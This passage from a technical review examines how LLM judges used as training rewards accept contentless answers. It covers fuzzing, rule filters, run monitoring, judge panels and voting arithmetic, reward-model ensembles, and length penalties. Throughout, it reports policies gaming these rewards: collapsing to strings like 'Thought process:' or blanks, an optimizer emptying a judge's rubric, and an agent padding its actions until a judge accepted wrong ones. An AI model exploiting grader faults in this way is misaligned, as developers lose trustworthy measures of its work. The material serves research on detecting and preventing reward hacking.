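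They also sampled 16 answers from the starting policy on each of 250 problems, to see which strings it was likely to produce. Those 4,000 answers, about 5% of what one of their training runs uses, were enough to predict which string the policy would exploit first. Testing the exact string matters because a judge's FPR for one string differed by up to 67 points from its average for similar strings.

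A fixed list can't cover strings that nobody has thought of. Gupta and Joshi describe how Li, Wu and Liu used the judges' output probabilities to search for new ones, then fine-tuned a judge to reject what they found. In training, this cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. This is some of the best evidence that testing and repair can work, because the researchers trained policies against the repaired judge. However, a new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

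Fuzzing, a more general way to search, generates many altered inputs and looks for ones that a program handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to rule-based checkers for mathematics, code and structured commands to software tools. The method makes altered answers from templates, runs each through a lenient and a strict checker, and records every answer that only the lenient one accepts, to find where to add a rule.

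Ray's lenient mathematics checker accepted an answer if the first number in it was correct, and it passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and comparing numbers more precisely cut it to zero. In a test of existing software, the popular checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer.

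A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and all 40 correct answers in the test. But it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers in other formats. A third checker also had an FPR of zero, but only because it couldn't read any of the inputs. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many answers a checker accepts and can read, as well as its FPR.

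Ray planted the bugs in the main experiments and used simple search programs in place of a language model in training. The results show that fuzzing finds faults in a checker, but they don't show that a policy would exploit those faults or that a judge is as easy to repair as a checker.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a similar test for a checker that includes a language-model judge. Its developers altered known correct actions, some in ways that should change the verdict and some in ways that shouldn't. When they also used the checker as a reward in training, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code until the judge accepted actions that were wrong. Adding a general check on output style stopped this in later runs.

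### Rejecting contentless answers by rule

Developers can also reject answers without content before they reach the judge. Blocking a single string helped little in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. A rule that requires some content blocks far more strings.

Such a rule for mathematics could follow their monitoring software, which treats a reply as a genuine attempt if it has a non-empty marked final answer or some mathematical work, meaning at least three digits or two mathematical expressions. The full set of detectors flagged all 6,123 bad answers in a test collection and none of 12,500 correct solutions. They used the software only for monitoring, so its effect as part of the reward is unknown. A policy could get past the rule by adding an arbitrary number, but that would give the judge a definite wrong answer, which most judges are good at rejecting.

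Checking a judge is harder for essays or advice, which have no marked answer. A rule could still reject blanks, punctuation and very short replies that end in a colon. It would have to give them the lowest available reward, which can be below zero under some rubrics.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that an output that fails a fixed check should always be rejected, however the judge rates it. The evidence comes from systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions, not from training a policy. In an early version, the optimizing model replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no readable scores, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 each time. Those scores happened to be slightly closer to the human ones, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the system kept the empty rubric.

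Wahi also plants "canary" cases that no honest system can pass, so passing one indicates cheating. A similar test for judges could pair some questions with deliberately false reference answers. The judge should then reject correct answers, and any string it still accepts would probably pass whatever the reference said.

### Monitoring a training run

Even a judge that passes every test may accept bad answers that the policy learns to produce later. The best safeguard is to score a sample of the policy's answers with a gold grader throughout training. Lyu and colleagues did this every 10 steps with 200 answers, but a smaller sample can be enough to raise suspicion. If 5% of the answers that the judge accepts are contentless, a random sample of 60 accepted answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

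Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a trusted score beside the training reward, and measure the judge's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. The grader that produces the trusted score needs to be free of the judge's mistakes. The experiments on reasoning judges by Liu and colleagues were weak because their trusted grader shared those mistakes.

Using the trusted grader for some of the rewards is only a partial fix. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker at every tenth step, policies that would otherwise have stopped improving learned slowly. Preventing a full collapse required the accurate checker at every second step, and even then the policies kept producing the phrase that fooled the faulty checker.

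Answer length is easy to track and can reveal a collapse quickly, as it did in the "Thought Process:" run. When a string came to dominate the answers in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, training finished in about 2.7 hours instead of 5.5 to 7 because the answers were so short.

Answer length can change for reasons other than exploitation. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments, answers grew from 837 to about 1,050 tokens whether the reward came from the judge or the answer key, so the increase wasn't a sign of exploitation. Zhu and Kang found that training on wrong reference answers made answers 5% to 24% shorter without any collapse. Some exploits, such as long runs of random characters or elaborate refusals, don't shorten answers.

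KL divergence also can't show by itself whether a policy has changed for the better. It rose sharply in the "Thought Process:" run, but it also rises when a policy learns something useful, and the published runs don't establish a level that separates good changes from bad ones. A sudden jump is still a reason to read some answers. Yue and Vance's policies gave up whole categories of question even under a strong KL penalty, so a low KL divergence doesn't prove safety either.

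Counting how often the most common reply appears is a more specific check. In both the "Thought Process:" run and the Granite run, a single reply made up most of the policy's answers after training. Few legitimate policies would give the same reply that often to questions with different answers. The count doesn't require a gold grader, and it works for strings that nobody thought to test.

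## Using several judges or several votes

A single judge might accept "Thought process:" as an answer, so a developer can collect more verdicts. Repeated votes come from one judge that grades the same answer several times, with some randomness in its output. A panel, or jury, is a group of different judges, often from different companies. An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models. More verdicts can cancel an error that only some of them contain, but not an error they all share.

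### Ways of combining verdicts

The simplest rule is to average the scores. A majority vote accepts an answer if more than half the judges do, and unanimity accepts it only if they all do. The minimum rule uses the lowest score, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the same as unanimity. Another rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

$$r = \bar{s} - \lambda \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \bar{s})^2$$

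Here $s_j$ is the score from judge $j$, $\bar{s}$ is the average over $n$ judges, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The table applies these rules to hypothetical scores out of 9 from three judges. The penalty uses $\lambda = 0.1$, and a score of 5 or more counts as accepting the answer.

| Rule | Genuine attempt (5, 6, 4) | "Solution" (9, 9, 0) | "Solution" (9, 9, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
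| Average | 5.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Minimum | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Average minus penalty | 4.9 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Majority | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Unanimity | Reject | Reject | Accept |

When two of the three judges overrate "Solution", the average ranks it above the genuine attempt, while the minimum and the penalty rank it below. Requiring unanimity rejects both answers. When all three overrate it, every rule gives it the highest possible reward, including the penalty rule, because the penalty is zero when the judges agree.

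### Independent judges

Suppose three judges each accept a wrong answer with probability $f$, and their errors are independent. A majority accepts it with probability

$$3f^2(1-f) + f^3$$

and all three accept it with probability $f^3$. The same formulas apply to correct answers, with the TPR in place of $f$.

| Rule | FPR, if each judge's is 0.30 | FPR, if each judge's is 0.70 | TPR, if each judge's is 0.95 |
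|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Majority of 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Over 0.99 |
| All 3 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| All 9 | Under 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Majority voting reduces errors that fewer than half the judges make and increases errors that most of them make. Many judges wrongly accept "Solution" or "Thought process:" as a correct answer, so a majority vote can make this error more common. Requiring a unanimous vote lowers the false positive rate for both kinds of error, but it also rejects more correct answers with each added judge.

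If each judge accepts a string 30% of the time, averaging their yes-or-no verdicts gives the string an average reward of 0.30, however many judges there are. Adding judges makes the reward vary less from one answer to the next, but GRPO still reinforces the string if the group's average reward is below 0.30.

Real judges have different error rates. The next table combines rates that Zhao and colleagues measured on GSM8K with rates that Lyu and colleagues measured on their 471 problems. Both studies tested pointwise judges one at a time, with reference answers, so the combined figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. All figures are percentages.

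| Panel | String | Each judge's FPR | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o | "Solution" | 90.5, 82.2, 40.1 | 84 | 30 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 84.7, 0, 69 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 3.2, 1.5, 86 | 4 | Under 0.1 |

The judges in the top row come from three companies, yet a majority vote among them would accept "Solution" about twice as often as GPT-4o does alone. Under majority voting, the second panel rarely accepts "Thought process:" because only one member is prone to accepting it. Two members are prone to accepting "{", so the majority usually accepts it.

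Requiring unanimity also guarantees that the panel accepts a string no more often than its strictest member does, even if the judges' errors aren't independent. This is most useful when the judges have different weaknesses. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 40.1% of the time and General-Verifier accepted it 0.2% of the time, so together they could accept it at most 0.2% of the time. Both often accepted a blank space, GPT-4o 35.9% of the time and General-Verifier 53.4%, so the pair might still accept one on up to 35.9% of questions. If one judge rejects every string in the test, as xVerify-0.5B nearly did, adding other judges gives little extra protection and may cause the panel to reject more correct answers.

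### Written reasoning and five votes

Repeated votes help only if the judge's verdict on the same answer varies. Suppose a judge accepts an answer that is just a colon on 30% of questions. A majority of five votes would lower the rate to 16% if each vote had an independent 30% chance of accepting the colon on any question. But if the judge always accepted the colon on the same 30% of questions, the rate would stay at 30% regardless of the number of votes.

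Zhao and colleagues tested repeated votes together with written reasoning. In the ordinary setup, the judge gave a single one-word verdict at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness. In the other, the judge wrote out its reasoning step by step before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts at temperature 0.2. The table gives the average false positive rate (FPR) over the ten contentless strings, in per cent, for both setups.

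| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 → 5.3 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 66.2 → 43.4 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 34.5 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 76.6 → 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 95.5 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 83.4 → 96.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 87.7 → 82.8 |
| AIME | 54.0 → 38.1 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 89.1 → 57.4 |

With the new setup, Qwen2.5-72B accepted almost no contentless answers on one test set but accepted more than before on another. The 7B judge got worse on all five sets. It had been one of the safer judges on GSM8K, but with the new setup it accepted almost nine in ten contentless answers there. A fourth judge, Llama 3 8B, improved on every set, most of all on AIME, where the share of contentless answers it accepted fell from 82.0% to 7.9%.

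The experiment changed the reasoning, the number of votes and the temperature together, so it can't separate their effects. But voting alone can't explain the largest changes. If the five votes on a reply are independent draws, a majority vote can reach an 87.6% acceptance rate only if single reasoned verdicts have a rate of at least 73%. The rate for the 7B judge's one-word verdicts was 12.8%, so most of the increase must have come from something other than voting, probably the reasoning. By the same arithmetic, the 72B judge's single reasoned verdicts on Multi-subject RLVR had an acceptance rate of at most 19%, so most of that improvement didn't come from voting either.

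The pattern partly fits the idea that judges solve the question themselves. Room to reason would let a 7B model solve grade-school arithmetic and compare its answer with the reference, but it would help much less on AIME problems, where the false positive rate hardly changed. The Llama 3 8B results are harder to explain this way. A developer who wants to use reasoning or repeated votes therefore has to test that exact setup on the kind of question the policy will be given.

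### Judges that make the same mistakes

Different judges often fail on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common label.

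Kohli recorded each judge's errors as a list of zeros and ones and calculated the correlation between every two lists. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the number of independent votes that would carry about the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

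The result was similar in pairwise judging, where the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. The majority was right on 92.7% of the pairs and the best single judge on 95.5%. The best judge also beat the majority on two of the three sentence-pair datasets and was within 0.2 points of it on the third. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or by estimated error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

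Verga and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge across six datasets. Kohli argues that the two results are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average individual judge rather than the best one. A developer without trusted labels can't tell which judge is best, so a panel can be a reasonable choice.

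A panel can help even when its judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, used 21 judge configurations that were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

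Kohli found a much smaller benefit from mixing families. On the main dataset, the correlation between judges was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Having the judges reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. The fact that judges come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they will make different mistakes.

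Shared errors reduce both the benefits and the harms of voting. The table below uses a simple model in which three judges all give the same verdict with probability 0.39 and otherwise vote independently, so any two verdicts have a correlation of 0.39.

| Rule and each judge's rate | Independent | Correlation 0.39 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, FPR 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Majority, FPR 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
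| Unanimity, FPR 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Unanimity, FPR 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Unanimity, TPR 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Unanimity loses the most. It would cut an FPR of 0.30 to 0.03 with independent judges, but only to 0.13 here.

The correlations that Kohli and *SynthAVE* report come from ordinary items, and the correlation on contentless answers could be higher or lower. Developers can test a panel directly without estimating it. They can submit each contentless answer to every judge on the same questions, apply the voting rule to each question, and count how often the panel accepts the answer.

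### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members differed before reward-model fine-tuning than when they diverged only during it. Even then, all members shared some failures, which a policy could exploit.

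Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why shared failures survive. Suppose each evaluator's error on an answer is $c + u_j$, where $c$ is the same for all of them and $u_j$ belongs to evaluator $j$ alone. If these parts are independent, the average of $n$ evaluators has an error with variance

$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{n}$$

and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores, is

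$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

Adding evaluators reduces the second part of the error but not the first, which all the evaluators share. If each part has a variance of 0.5, four evaluators reduce the total from 1 to 0.625, and no number of evaluators can bring it below 0.5. The shared part doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement, so a penalty for disagreement can't detect it.

No analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the evaluators share. If every evaluator overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as they would be for an answer that is two points better and graded accurately. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as an answer key or human labels. A gold grader also works, but any random errors it makes will look in the analysis like errors that all the evaluators share.

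Afrin and Shihab also compared the rules on real answers, using five evaluators to pick the best of 32 answers to each GSM8K question. A very small model wrote the answers, and only 3% of them were correct. On 120 test questions, averaging the five evaluators led to a correct pick 10.0% of the time. The rate was 10.8% for both the minimum and the penalized average, a difference of one question, and 7.5% for the best single evaluator. None of the rules was clearly better than the plain average.

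Using all five evaluators beat using one by 2.8 percentage points, averaged across the possible choices of single evaluator, and reduced how much the evaluators overrated the selected answer. However, the experiment only tested selecting answers, and a policy in training can keep moving towards any error the evaluators still share.

### Panels as the training reward

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a panel of judges as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and science questions, using pointwise judges that scored each answer against a rubric. With a single judge, the trained model scored from 0.296 to 0.339 on the HealthBench medical test, depending on which of five judges they used. The untrained model scored 0.257.

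Averaging two judges gave little benefit. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone produced a score of 0.296, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone produced 0.338, and their average produced 0.307. The average therefore did worse than the better judge alone.

The researchers then excluded answers that the two judges scored more than 1.2 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5. They replaced each excluded answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group. Its advantage was then zero, so it had no direct effect on training. This removed about 5% of answers and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347.

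Their best version used DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and gave more weight to the more confident judge. For each judge, the researchers took the probabilities of the five possible scores and calculated the expected score $E_j$ and the variance $\text{Var}_j$. The combined score was

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Var}_j}$$

The policy scored 0.330 with only this weighting, slightly lower than with either judge alone. It scored 0.364 with both the weighting and the exclusion rule.

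These gains are promising but uncertain. Small changes to the exclusion threshold had large, irregular effects. On a 1,000-prompt subset of HealthBench, the score was 0.314 with no exclusion, 0.301 with a threshold of 1.0 points, 0.330 with 1.2 and 0.273 with 1.4. The researchers chose the threshold of 1.2 using that subset, which belongs to the same benchmark as the final test. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, where they repeated the training five times, the best panel did not score significantly higher than the best single judge (0.412 versus 0.406). GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, though the panel still came first when a model from another family regraded the answers.

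Suppose two judges both give one genuine answer a 4 and two others a 2, but disagree about "{", which one scores 5 and the other 1. Averaging gives "{" a score of 3 and an advantage of +0.30, so training reinforces it. Its advantage is 0 under the exclusion rule and −1.15 under the minimum. Excluding the answer prevents the false reward but also discards the second judge's correct rejection, so training doesn't directly push the policy away from "{". If both judges give "{" a 5, the exclusion rule doesn't apply because they agree, and "{" gets the largest advantage in the group under all three methods.

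Judges can also share the error of rejecting correct answers. In Yue and Vance's experiments, policies trained with a majority vote of five judges still learned to refuse most of the questions about former capitals that they had known how to answer. Requiring a unanimous vote could make this worse, since it would take only one judge to reject a whole category of correct answers.

A panel can also check a training run without supplying the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used the panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 this way, and counted the training judge as wrong only when all three panel members rejected a criterion that the judge had credited. This rule makes the count conservative, because one lenient panel member is enough to hide an error. It also requires three calls to frontier models for every criterion checked, though a developer can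 make fewer calls by checking only a sample of answers at intervals.

### Training one judge on a panel's discussions

Running a panel on every answer takes a lot of compute, and letting its members discuss their verdicts takes even more. In *JudgePanel*, an August 2026 paper from Amazon, Qian, Zhang and colleagues trained a single 14-billion-parameter judge to write out such a discussion. The judge compares two answers and doesn't need a reference answer.

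The researchers began with 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. Several strong models judged each pair separately and gave a confidence level. If they disagreed, they read one another's arguments and could change their verdicts. A final judge settled any remaining disagreement. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions whose final verdict matched the human label and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts, useful changes of position, good decisions about whether to hold a discussion, and the right format. Among the penalties for poor decisions about discussion, the largest was for holding one that turned a correct initial majority into a wrong verdict.

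The resulting judge was right on 74.5% of pairs in JudgeBench, a difficult test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The best of the other models tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right on 67.1%. When each pair was shown in both orders, the judge chose correctly both times on 68.0% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 53.0% for the DeepSeek model. On RewardBench, the judge scored 91.3% and its best competitor scored 90.5%.

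The human labels supply information that agreement within a panel can't. If every panel member preferred the wrong answer, the researchers used the human label to catch the mistake and discarded the discussion. However, this filtering could remove only errors that occurred in those 20,000 pairs, which came from ordinary chatbot conversations. At deployment, a single model writes all the speakers' parts, so their errors could be more alike than those of separate models. The benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed pairs, and Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges showed that such accuracy can be a poor predictor of what happens when a policy trains against the judge.

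## Controls on response length

Many judges and reward models favor longer answers, and combining judges can't remove a preference they all share. Policies trained against them learn to pad their answers. To counter this, developers use length controls, which lower an answer's reward or test score as it gets longer. These controls rely on the judge to reject answers that are too short to be useful. If the judge accepts blank answers or ones that contain only an opening phrase, a length control can make the problem worse, because it penalizes the shortest answers least.

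### Why answers get longer

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form. In *A Long Way to Go*, an early measurement of this, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies against reward models on three tasks, then grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands. If a policy had improved in ways other than length, its rewards should have risen within each band.

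They also trained policies with a reward that ignored content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

where $L$ is a target length. The win rates in the table are against the starting model, according to a set of simulated human raters.

| Task | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
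| Web questions | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as using the reward models. The simulated raters are language models and may themselves rate longer answers higher, so the win rates probably overstate the real improvement.

The human and synthetic preferences used to train the reward models were only mildly biased toward longer answers, preferring them in 56% to 63% of pairs. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 with length.

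Newer models have the same problem. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against a 2025 reward model. On a chat test, Qwen3-8B's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With a length control, it scored 92.8 using 1,178 tokens, so the extra length was unnecessary. On a second test, which corrects for length, ordinary GRPO also more than doubled the length of the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers, and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

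### Charging for each token

The simplest control subtracts a fixed cost for every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,L(y)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the answer's length and $\alpha$ is the price per token. Singhal and colleagues used a version that adjusts to the spread of the rewards:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where $N$ is the longest length they wanted and $\sigma$ is a running average of the rewards' standard deviation. A blank answer therefore gets a bonus of one standard deviation, and an answer of $N$ tokens gets none. On two of the three tasks, the reward didn't rise during training with this penalty. On the conversation task, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but the simulated raters preferred them to the unpenalized policy's answers only 44% of the time.

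### Separating length from quality

Another approach is to remove the length preference from the reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. They trained the sum of the two to predict human choices, and added a term to the loss:

$$\left|\rho(r^Q, L)\right| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with answer length. Minimizing this pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. A further term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. When the policy trains, the developer discards $r^L$ and uses only $r^Q$.

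The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and the model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. When the better answer was the shorter one, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still below chance. Both GPT-4 and a group of eight students preferred policies trained this way to policies that were trained with a per-token penalty and gave responses of similar length.

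This method doesn't reward brevity, so a blank answer gets no direct bonus. It also doesn't correct a quality score that overrates blank answers for reasons other than length. It requires training a reward model, so a developer who prompts a general-purpose judge can't apply it directly.

### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward to adjust, but it still lengthens answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained policies on dialogue pairs in which the preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76. The policies wrote answers about twice as long as either.

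To counter this, they subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward and repeated the derivation of DPO. The new loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(z + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)$$

where $z$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the ordinary DPO loss. When the preferred answer $y_w$ is longer than the rejected answer $y_l$, the extra term makes the loss smaller, so the pair changes the policy less. When the preferred answer is shorter, the pair changes the policy more. In their experiments, this kept answers close to the starting model's length. At equal average length, the win rate on dialogue was nearly 20% higher than with ordinary DPO restrained by a high $\beta$.

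When a pair contains a blank, however, the term favours the blank. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, their setting for dialogue, an 80-token answer has a disadvantage of 0.8 against a blank. At the start of training, a pair in which the judge prefers the blank has a weight of 0.69, and a pair in which it prefers the answer has a weight of 0.31. In ordinary DPO both weights are 0.5. The loss would therefore push the policy towards the blank unless the judge chose the answer in more than 69% of such pairs. For a 400-token answer, the threshold is 98%. Few preference datasets contain blanks, but a developer who builds pairs from a partly collapsed policy's answers could have many.

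### Length-controlled evaluation

Developers also correct for length when they compare finished models. AlpacaEval is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that simply asking the baseline model for concise or detailed answers moved its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. They fitted a regression to the verdicts:

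$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta \text{len}}{\text{std}(\Delta \text{len})}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for the quality of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$, $\phi$ measures the effect of the length difference $\Delta\text{len}$, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating the win rate estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The range of win rates between concise and detailed answers shrank to 41.9–51.6%, and the correlation with rankings from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

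Truncating answers can also inflate the corrected score. In one test, GPT-4's answers were cut to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, so the judge correctly rejected nearly all the fragments. But the regression attributed the losses to length and removed that effect, which raised the score to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers separately, inflated the score by 40.8 points.

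The fragments are nearly contentless, so this is one of the few direct results on how pairwise judging treats such answers. The judge handled them well, but the length correction introduced an error. A developer who uses a length-controlled score to monitor training should therefore check the uncorrected score too. Dubois and colleagues suggest that their method could also correct rewards during training, where a policy might learn on its own to truncate its answers.

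### When a penalty favours a blank answer

In a hypothetical example, a pairwise judge compares a 400-token answer with a blank one, and the winner receives a reward of 1. A penalty of 0.0005 per token lowers the longer answer's reward by 0.20. The table shows the average rewards.

| How often the judge prefers the answer | Answer | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
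| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.05 |

A length penalty is safe only if the judge's preference for real answers is strong enough to outweigh it. If the judge prefers the real answer with 55% probability, the penalty can still leave the blank with the higher reward. With the same penalty and a 95% preference, the real answer earns more.

A larger group needs a better judge. Comparisons between two blanks, or between two equally good answers, average one half whatever the judge's accuracy, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of answer. If the penalty on a genuine answer is $c$, the answer has to beat a blank with a probability above

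$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{G-1}{G}\,c$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group.

| Answer length | Penalty | Break-even, 2 answers | Break-even, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.05 | 52.5% | 54.4% |
| 400 tokens | 0.20 | 60% | 67.5% |
| 800 tokens | 0.40 | 70% | 85% |
| 1,600 tokens | 0.80 | 90% | None |

With eight answers in a group, even a perfect judge can't protect the 1,600-token answer.

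These break-even points are based on average rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change them. If one verdict decides a two-answer group, the winner's advantage is always +1, so a penalty of 0.20 makes no difference. The example applies more directly when the reward is the judge's probability, or when the software omits the division.

In pointwise judging, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the length penalty more dangerous. Suppose the policy gives seven wrong 400-token answers and one blank to a hard question, and the judge correctly rejects all eight. Without a penalty, the policy learns nothing from the group. With the penalty, the wrong answers score −0.20 and the blank scores 0. If the software divides by eight when it computes the variance, the blank gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. A penalty one tenth the size would give the same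 advantages.

### Runs in which answers became too short

Researchers have documented several collapses under length penalties, mostly on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards. Li and colleagues tried per-token penalties of several strengths, and in every case the answers quickly shortened and the task reward fell sharply. They explain that under an additive penalty, a policy can increase its total reward by shortening its answers without improving them. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes the same sudden drop in both length and accuracy, and links it to groups in which the rewards are nearly equal. In *Step-GRPO* (2026), a fixed penalty reduced accuracy from about 82% to 74% as the answers shortened.

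These policies left out reasoning they needed, which supports the mechanism in the example, but the papers don't describe its most extreme outcome, blank replies.

Answers can also shrink when there is no length penalty. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a policy was rewarded only for the correct final label, and its explanations fell from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some explanations had no meaningful content, though the label after them still answered the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO, grew without limit under a rubric reward with no length penalty, and stayed stable when the researchers combined the rubric reward with a length penalty.

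### Safer penalties

The table applies several alternatives to the 400-token answer and the blank, with the judge that prefers the answer 55% of the time.

| Control | Answer | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.0005 per token | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.0005 per token, minimum length of 20 tokens | 0.35 | −1 |
| 0.0005 per token of distance from a 400-token target | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.0005 per token above 500 tokens | 0.55 | 0.45 |
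| 0.0005 per token, charged only to winners | 0.44 | 0.45 |

A minimum length is the most direct protection against blank answers. Answers below the minimum must receive a lower reward than any genuine answer can, so the table uses −1 instead of 0. The minimum has to suit the task, because a 20-token minimum would reject "102" as the answer to 17 × 6. A policy could still meet the minimum with long strings of random characters, like those in the runs by Huang and colleagues. A two-sided length target discourages blanks more gradually, but it penalizes good answers whose natural length differs from the target.

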